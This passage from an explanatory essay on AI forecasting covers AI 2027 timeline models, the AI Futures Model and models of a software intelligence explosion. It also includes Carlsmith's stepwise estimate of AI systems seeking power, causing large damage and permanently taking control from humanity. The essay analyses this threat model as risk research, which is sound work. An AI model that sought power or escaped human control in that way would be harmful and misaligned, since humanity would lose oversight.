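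The forecasters preferred their other method, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They had fitted a curve to past scores, but the code instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in.

Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 reward, and agreed that a graph the team had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model. He defended using judgement to adjust the RE-Bench dates. He also defended including factors that nobody had measured, because a model without them would leave out much that mattered. He agreed that the exact accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but expected some acceleration because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

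The critique shows that the data could not determine which curve was right, and Lifland's reply doesn't really dispute this. But the critique doesn't show that a superhuman coder by 2027 was impossible. Lifland held that even someone confident that the trend had no built-in acceleration should give that outcome more than a 10% chance, if they accepted the rest of the model. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the code with the accelerating curve's probability set to about zero, and still holds that such models have practical value.

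The companion forecast of what happens after the superhuman coder relies even more on judgement. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the coder arrives in March 2027 and estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help. They then divided each estimate by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

| Next milestone | Years for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Median arrival |
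|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| AI far better than any human AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

In the first row, a speed-up of about 11, roughly the geometric mean of 5 and 25, reduces four years to about four months. Across the three rows, 118 years of human research are reduced to 13 months. The speed-ups came partly from asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The 80% range for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

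In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They considered this unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

### The AI Futures Model

That month the AI Futures Project also replaced both forecasts with a single model. Like Cotra's report, the model centers on effective compute, but it includes a feedback loop. Researchers, AI systems and computation for experiments together improve the software, which raises effective compute. This produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. Improvements also become harder to find as the work proceeds. The forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they have chosen (a Monte Carlo simulation).

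The first milestone is now an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The team originally estimated how much effective compute this takes by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a length they thought sufficient. The model then tracks how AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, grows.

With middle values for every input, the accelerating version of the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. Most of this five-year difference came from repairs to the model rather than from eight months of new AI systems. About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns by mistake. Another year came from counting the computation that experiments use, and another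 from slower growth in computing power and staff. Only about one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mainly the growth of time horizons.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

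In August the team added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where u is the uplift. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and 20 for an automated coder:

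5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The three methods produced similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the team said they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace all human AI researchers was 2031, and by August 2026 he gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues then all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A four-year shift in under a year may be the right response to surprising evidence, but it also suggests that the earlier distributions were too narrow or the model was too sensitive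 to recent news.

### Six steps at 80%

The models discussed so far add up times. Forecasters can also split an event into steps that must all happen and multiply the probabilities of those steps. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method to estimate the risk that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

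| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
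| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. The steps let readers see where they disagree with him. Someone who would give the third step 80% instead of 40%, but accepts his other estimates, gets about 10%.

The method can also push the answer down without anyone noticing. Suppose a forecaster finds each of six steps likely and gives each of them 80%. The product is

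0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

so an event made entirely of likely steps comes out as unlikely. With 90% for each step the answer is 53%, and with 70% it is 12%. Few people can tell a feeling of 80% from a feeling of 90%, and here the difference doubles the result.

Yudkowsky calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver imagined six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's chance of winning it was about 2%. But a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the later ones should be higher.

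A made-up case shows how large the effect of such correlation can be. Suppose that there is an 80% chance that the world is one where every step is easy, with a 95% chance each, and a 20% chance that every step is hard, with a 20% chance each. Any single step then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. The chance of all six is

0.8 × 0.95⁶ + 0.2 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.59

which is more than twice 26%. A forecaster who conditions properly would give 80% to the first step, 91% to the second, 94% to the third and about 95% to the others, because every success makes the easy world more likely.

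The objection also applies to routes that the list leaves out. If the six steps have a 26% chance of all succeeding, and another route leads to the same event in a fifth of the cases where they don't, the total probability is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.2, or about 41%. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Cotra's single route to transformative AI.

Carlsmith's defenders can reply that he stated each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is exact and doesn't require the steps to be independent. His figure also covers only one kind of catastrophe, so other routes would add to the total risk without making his figure wrong. The remaining doubt is that someone who conditions on the earlier steps may still fail to imagine how different the world would be by step five. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

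People also make the opposite mistake and overlook how many things have to go right, as Kahneman's textbook team did. Forecasters would make this mistake again if they stopped multiplying probabilities.

A forecaster can check for both errors by splitting the opposite outcome as well. If avoiding a catastrophe also seems to require six things, each with a probability of 80%, multiplying them gives a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of catastrophe. The two estimates for catastrophe, 26% and 74%, can't both be right, and the gap between them shows how much they depend on the way the forecaster divided the question.

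### When does more detail help?

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true. Lifland acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he says that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful to think through. Specific predictions can also be checked against what happens. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

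Adding an input to a forecasting model adds information if people can estimate that input better than they can estimate the date of AGI directly. They can do this for the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms, although Cotra got the efficiency of algorithms wrong. Her model made it possible to find and correct that error, which a bare guess of 2050 would not have done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that independent institutions routinely test the assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with what happens.

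The weights on the anchors and the 95 years of human research before superintelligence fail the test because nobody can estimate them more reliably than the date itself. Using them mostly replaces a guess about the date with guesses that look more technical. The same is true of the horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one based on an impression, and this removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimated pace. Adding more such inputs can make a model worse, because a forecaster with nine or more of them and 11 data points can fit almost any date.

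Uplift is a more promising input because companies can measure it, though estimates so far differ. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2029 if uplift is 1.2 in August 2026, and in September 2027 if it is 4. A careful experiment inside one AI company could remove much of that 20-month difference.

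## Why do models disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would happen?

Forecasts of an automated coder concern when AI will take over AI research, not what happens afterwards. Progress might jump to a faster pace and stay there, jump and then slow down, or keep accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic on how much of this research AI already does. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%.

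Chan and colleagues call faster progress an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research while hardware stays the same. Better software can speed up further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### The growth equation

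Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and c is a constant. Software is twice as efficient if the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A, the level of software, gives the percentage growth rate, c × E^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1 and no researchers are added, that rate halves each time A doubles.

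While people do the research, a company can keep up the growth rate only by hiring. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of the software divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel if the software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. That ratio is the returns to software research:

r = λ/β

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

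dA/dt = c′ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. In that case, each doubling of the software doubles the workforce, which then achieves more than one further doubling before ideas become too hard to find. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling, although the software never stops improving.

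(This is the equation dA/dt = k × Aⁿ from Ord's paper, with n = 1 + λ − β. Ord uses the letter r for that exponent. Here r always means λ/β, and the two quantities pass 1 at the same point.)

Li and colleagues give the central values that Chan and colleagues use as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. (A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace.) Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, as Li and colleagues assume, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and all of them together take

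4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

Like the population formula, the equation must fail before the 19 months are up, but Chan and colleagues conclude from the earlier part of the curve that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

The value of r alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Forethought, 2025) uses median values equivalent to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. These give an r of 1.2, not far from 1.39. But λ − β is only 0.05, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, and the same sum gives 11 years instead of 19 months.

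Davidson and Houlden also expect software progress to jump immediately to about eight times its recent pace when AI takes over the research. That jump shortens the 11 years to about 17 months. This is close to the 19 months above, but most of the speed now comes from the jump and very little from the feedback loop.

### How researchers measure r

Over a period of steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. For example, Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training computer vision systems, which recognise images, doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

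Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made a similar estimate for computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates for computer vision and for language models. The table uses the figures that Tadepalli collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and adds the central value from Chan and colleagues.

| Estimate | Domain | Central r | Range |
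|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI research, building on Ho and Whitfill | 1.39 | 1.2–1.9 (central estimates for three subfields) |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but they are weaker evidence for an explosion than four precise, independent estimates would be. Of the four ranges that allow for error in a single estimate, only the one for language models is entirely above 1. The estimates also share data and researchers. Ho worked on three and Davidson on two, and Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's work on computer vision.

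Davidson and Houlden's figure also depends on a chain of adjustments.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware no longer reaches new scales, where easy discoveries are waiting | 1.7 |
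| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The steps are reasonable, but most of their sizes are guesses. The doubling in the second row, for instance, is a compromise between 1.7, from toy experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Someone who rejected both upward steps but accepted the cuts for compute and hardware would get about 0.6 before the last row. Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork significantly influences their results, and they set their range at a factor of three either side of 1.2.

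The underlying data are also flawed. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Counting the staff of AI companies instead leaves out academics. If outside research grew more slowly than the companies did, the true r is higher than an estimate based on company staff.

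Estimates of the gains in efficiency differ even more. Tadepalli lists four, ranging from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 3.2 a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4, depending on which estimate one divides by that growth.

The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computation. The other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6 over those 11 years. If past gains relied this heavily on growing hardware, they are a poor guide to what AI could achieve with fixed hardware.

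Applying even a perfect measurement of past r to an intelligence explosion would require a large extrapolation. Economists designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion that number would grow by factors of thousands. The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, which implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

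It also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions for an explosion, one on efficiency and one on the range of tasks AI can do. Ord makes the related point that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

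Models also differ on whether r stays constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a limit, since no program running on a pocket calculator could match a human expert, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Progress then slows, whereas it would accelerate forever if r stayed at 1.2.

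### Would AI researchers run short of computers?

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computers. If the number of researchers grows rapidly while hardware stays fixed, each researcher gets a smaller share of the computing power, so research output may not grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. They suppose that research effort combines compute for experiments, K, with the labour of researchers, L, in the form

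E = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

The exponent of 2/3 is their estimate of the share of OpenAI's research spending that goes on compute. With K fixed, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 2^(1/3), so the effective value of r falls by two-thirds. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. The same data now imply a slowdown instead of an explosion.

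That formula is only one possibility. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general one:

E = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ equals 1, the equation becomes Ho and Whitfill's formula. The table sets γ at 2/3, holds compute fixed and increases labour.

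| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 3.0 times | 112,000 times | r above 1 |
| 1 (Ho and Whitfill's formula) | 2.2 times | 100 times | r above 3 |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | β below 0 |

In the last row, no number of AI researchers can raise effort by more than half. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

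Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so a large rise in compute per employee would suggest that companies could easily substitute one for the other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

They then allowed for the growth of AI models. A test on a small model may reveal little about a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest systems. Those experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the systems have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. With this change, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without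 extra experiments.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments. If the first estimate described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

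Davidson and Houlden think the bottleneck is milder than dividing r by three implies. They argue that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading system. Companies now have far more compute, but each leading system also takes far more, so the number of these experiments they can run hasn't increased, yet software has still improved. Freezing compute would therefore slow software progress less than it seems, and they cut r by a quarter at this step, from 4 to 3.

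This is a good reason to doubt the factor of three. But it also means there is little historical evidence about what happens when researchers vastly outnumber experiments, because the ratio has never been close to what an explosion would involve.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers a broader version of the objection, in which bottlenecks anywhere in research hold back the rest. It finds that they don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. However, the model includes research in other sectors and lets higher output pay for more research, so it doesn't show that software progress could explode on fixed hardware.

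A forecaster who thinks compute will stop a software explosion might still expect one that includes hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These are the researchers' own judgements. The loops that involve chips would take longer to get going.

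### Rounds of improvement take time

Ord has an objection that applies even if r is well above 1 and compute is plentiful. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so an AI that gets slightly better immediately contributes slightly more. But real improvements come in rounds. An AI has an idea, someone or something tests it, and a training run puts it into a new system, which only then starts work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

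A smooth curve describes feedback well enough when each round is short. For example, if a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl grows in steps only about a tenth of a second apart. A round of AI improvement can take months, so a smooth curve may describe it less well.

Ord proves that capability can reach infinity on a definite date only if it grows without limit as the rounds continue and the infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of them fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, whatever the value of r.

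The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which the rounds do get short enough. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

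After four years the speed is infinite. Now suppose each round must take at least three months, perhaps because a factory or a training run needs that long. The first four rounds are unchanged, and every later one takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
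| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | – | about 540 million times |

Computer speeds in the two columns are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the version with a minimum settles into ordinary exponential growth, with speeds increasing 16-fold each year. Those four doublings would have taken eight years at the original pace. This counts as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but if the definition requires progress to keep accelerating, the explosion ended before four years had passed.

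Even if each round takes a minimum amount of time, growth can be faster than exponential, because the improvement in each round can get larger. If each three-month round squared the speed instead of doubling it, 16 times the original speed would become 256 times, then 65,536 times, then more than 4 billion times within nine months. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential but stays finite at every date.

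Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the growth equation itself, with a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. With a three-month delay and the central r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that.

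Whether there is a minimum is an empirical question, though Ord's case for one is strong. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, take only seconds. But these loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too. Training runs for leading systems can currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list possible ways around this, such as repeatedly improving the same system after its main training or using better methods to shorten that training, but they say there is no direct evidence of how far either could go.

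To produce an infinite result in a finite time, the rounds must also shrink fast enough. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and later rounds shrink towards zero. This is too slow, because the first hundred rounds take a little over five years, and the total eventually exceeds any length of time.

Ord expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the research, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off near some limit. Ord thinks this would still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

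### Telling the models apart

Faster progress over the next year or two won't settle the question, because all of these models allow for a speed-up while AI takes over human tasks. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, for example, is consistent with all of them. The models differ on what happens after AI has taken over all of those tasks.

Growth rates that keep rising wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen either. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, even though its early growth looks like the start of a curve that reaches infinity. The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI stopped making mistakes on METR's kind of task, even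 if that AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Experiments on compute look more promising. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. Only a few companies have enough compute for the large runs this test requires.

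An AI company could also hold compute fixed and give some teams ten times as many AI researchers. According to the elasticity table, this should multiply effort by about 3 if labour replaces compute easily, 2.2 under Ho and Whitfill's formula, and 1.4 if labour replaces compute poorly. These differences are measurable, but a modest measurement error could hide them. With a million times the labour, the multiplier ranges from 1.5 to 112,000, but the company could run that test only when the outcome was already unfolding.

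Estimating r better requires data that AI companies already hold. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports from companies, including how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, both for the main training of a new system and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times stopped falling at a few months while AI did a growing share of the research, that would be good evidence that generation times have a minimum.

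Some critics would rather study what still prevents AI from doing each research task. That would help estimate when research might be fully automated, but it wouldn't show whether r is above 1 afterwards.

Ord points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so even a high r measured accurately over one stretch would be evidence for an explosion but couldn't confirm it. The evidence could also come late. In a version of the model with random timing, Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement as it happens. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs to see nine of them to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. By then, on average, more than 90% of the time before the singularity has passed.

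## How much does uncertainty about a model's inputs change its answer?

Even if researchers agreed on a growth equation, they would still disagree about its inputs. Published estimates of r, for example, fall on both sides of 1. Forecasters can give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, but they then need a way to combine the ranges into one answer.

The marathon runner can do this with her model. Suppose she now knows that she slows down after 30 kilometres, but not by how much. Her half-marathon time could be anywhere from 1:55 to 2:05, and each kilometre after the 30th could take up to a quarter longer than the earlier ones. The midpoints of these ranges give a finish time of about 4:09, just inside her target of 4:10.

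A Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind the AI Futures Model, draws a half-marathon time and a slowdown from those ranges many thousands of times and counts how often she beats 4:10. She does so in about 57% of the draws, so the "yes" from the middle values was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### Six inputs and 200,000 draws

In October 2026 Tadepalli used this method to study whether a software intelligence explosion would happen. In the model, AI progress helps research by raising capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks). The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed.

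An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to grow fast enough. If AI becomes a thousand times more efficient at writing code but people must still choose every experiment, the research soon has to wait for the people. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Each condition is a ratio that must exceed 1. The one for efficiency is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI:

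efficiency returns = efficiency doublings per year / research effort doublings per year = 1.33 / 1.24 ≈ 1.07

The capability ratio is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli works it out from METR's time horizons. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon covers more of the work, and how much more depends on how the work divides between short and long tasks. Judging by the tasks METR has timed, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The formula is

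capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

and the table explains the symbols.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (doublings per year) | 1.33 | 0.61–2.91 | Four published estimates |
| g: growth in research effort (doublings per year) | 1.24 | 0.92–1.66 | Staff numbers at AI companies |
| h: growth in time horizons (doublings per year) | 2.78 | 2.27–3.40 | METR's results since 2023 |
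| s: share of horizon growth that comes from software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A study separating software from computing power |
| k: how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 96 tasks that METR timed, and a study of programmers |
| σ: how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Values assumed in economic models |

At the baseline inputs, capability returns are 3.45, far above 1. No single capability input can bring them below 1. They are still about 1.4 when either k or σ is at the bottom of its range, but they fall to 0.54 when both are. Testing the inputs one at a time would miss this, which is a reason to sample them all together.

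Tadepalli took 200,000 draws. Values near the baseline were the most likely for efficiency growth and horizon growth. Draws for the other four inputs were spread evenly across the range (on a logarithmic scale for g and k).

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
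| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in only 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the other 7%. A forecaster who used only best guesses would predict an explosion, because both baselines meet their conditions.

The median capability returns are well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baseline values than above them. The midpoints of the ranges are about 1.0 and 0.4, compared with baselines of 1.31 and 0.61. So the choice of endpoints for a range can affect the answer as much as the best guess inside it.

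### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

Tadepalli warns readers not to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when computing power was growing, and they don't represent anyone's considered credences. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research, and the baseline for k depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours.

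The range for an input can depend heavily on judgement, as it does for efficiency growth. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the highest of the four estimates, because it alone measures the cost of running AI, and a sixth to each of the others. The spread of the combined distribution is an average of the four margins of error, so it leaves out the disagreement between the estimates. As a result, the distribution is so narrow that 200,000 draws would almost certainly all be above the lowest estimate.

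Drawing from the four estimates separately, with the same weights, would restore that disagreement. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition would then hold in about 57% of draws, almost the same as before. But if the lowest estimate had half the weight and the others a sixth each, it would hold in only about a third of draws.

Every draw also depends on the model being right. The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could stop an explosion. It also leaves out full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely a more efficient one. Correcting either could make an explosion more likely. Taking more draws wouldn't fix these problems. With 200,000 draws, chance alone could move the 49% by only about 0.2 percentage points, but the real probability of an explosion is much less certain than that.

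Tadepalli is more confident in a different result, that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. If one of the reasons in this model prevents an explosion, it is more likely to be slow efficiency growth.

### Close to the threshold

The efficiency result is sensitive because its median is so close to 1. The draws roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An interval from 0.45 to 2.52 implies a standard deviation of

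ln(2.52 / 0.45) / 3.92 ≈ 0.44

on the logarithmic scale, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 3.92 standard deviations from end to end. The median of 1.07 is ln(1.07)/0.44, or 0.15 standard deviations, above the threshold, and 56% of a bell curve lies above a point that far below its middle. Lowering the median by a tenth, to 0.96, reduces this to 47%.

| Median returns | Share above 1 with the present spread | Share above 1 with a quarter of that spread |
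|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.96 | 47% | 37% |
| 1.07 | 56% | 73% |
| 1.20 | 66% | 95% |
| 1.39 | 77% | over 99% |

With the present spread, any median between 0.57 and 1.76 gives a share between 10% and 90%. Better data would narrow the spread, and a change of a tenth in the median would then matter much more, moving the share from 73% to 37%.

A policy idea in the paper also depends on this closeness. At the baseline, a regulator could prevent an explosion in the model by keeping efficiency returns about 6% lower. But if the true returns are 2, which is possible, a 6% cut would achieve very little. Across the whole distribution, the cut lowers the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition only from 56% to about 51%.

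In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain per point since coding agents launched is 9%, below this threshold, but they think it has been rising.

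Which side of a threshold a model is on may also make little difference for some time. In the basic growth equation with β = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the first three doublings of software efficiency take 13 months if r is 1.05 and 14 months if r is 0.95. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 39 and 53 months respectively. Only the first case is an explosion, but a government planning for the next two years would need much the same plans for both.

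### Finding out what to measure

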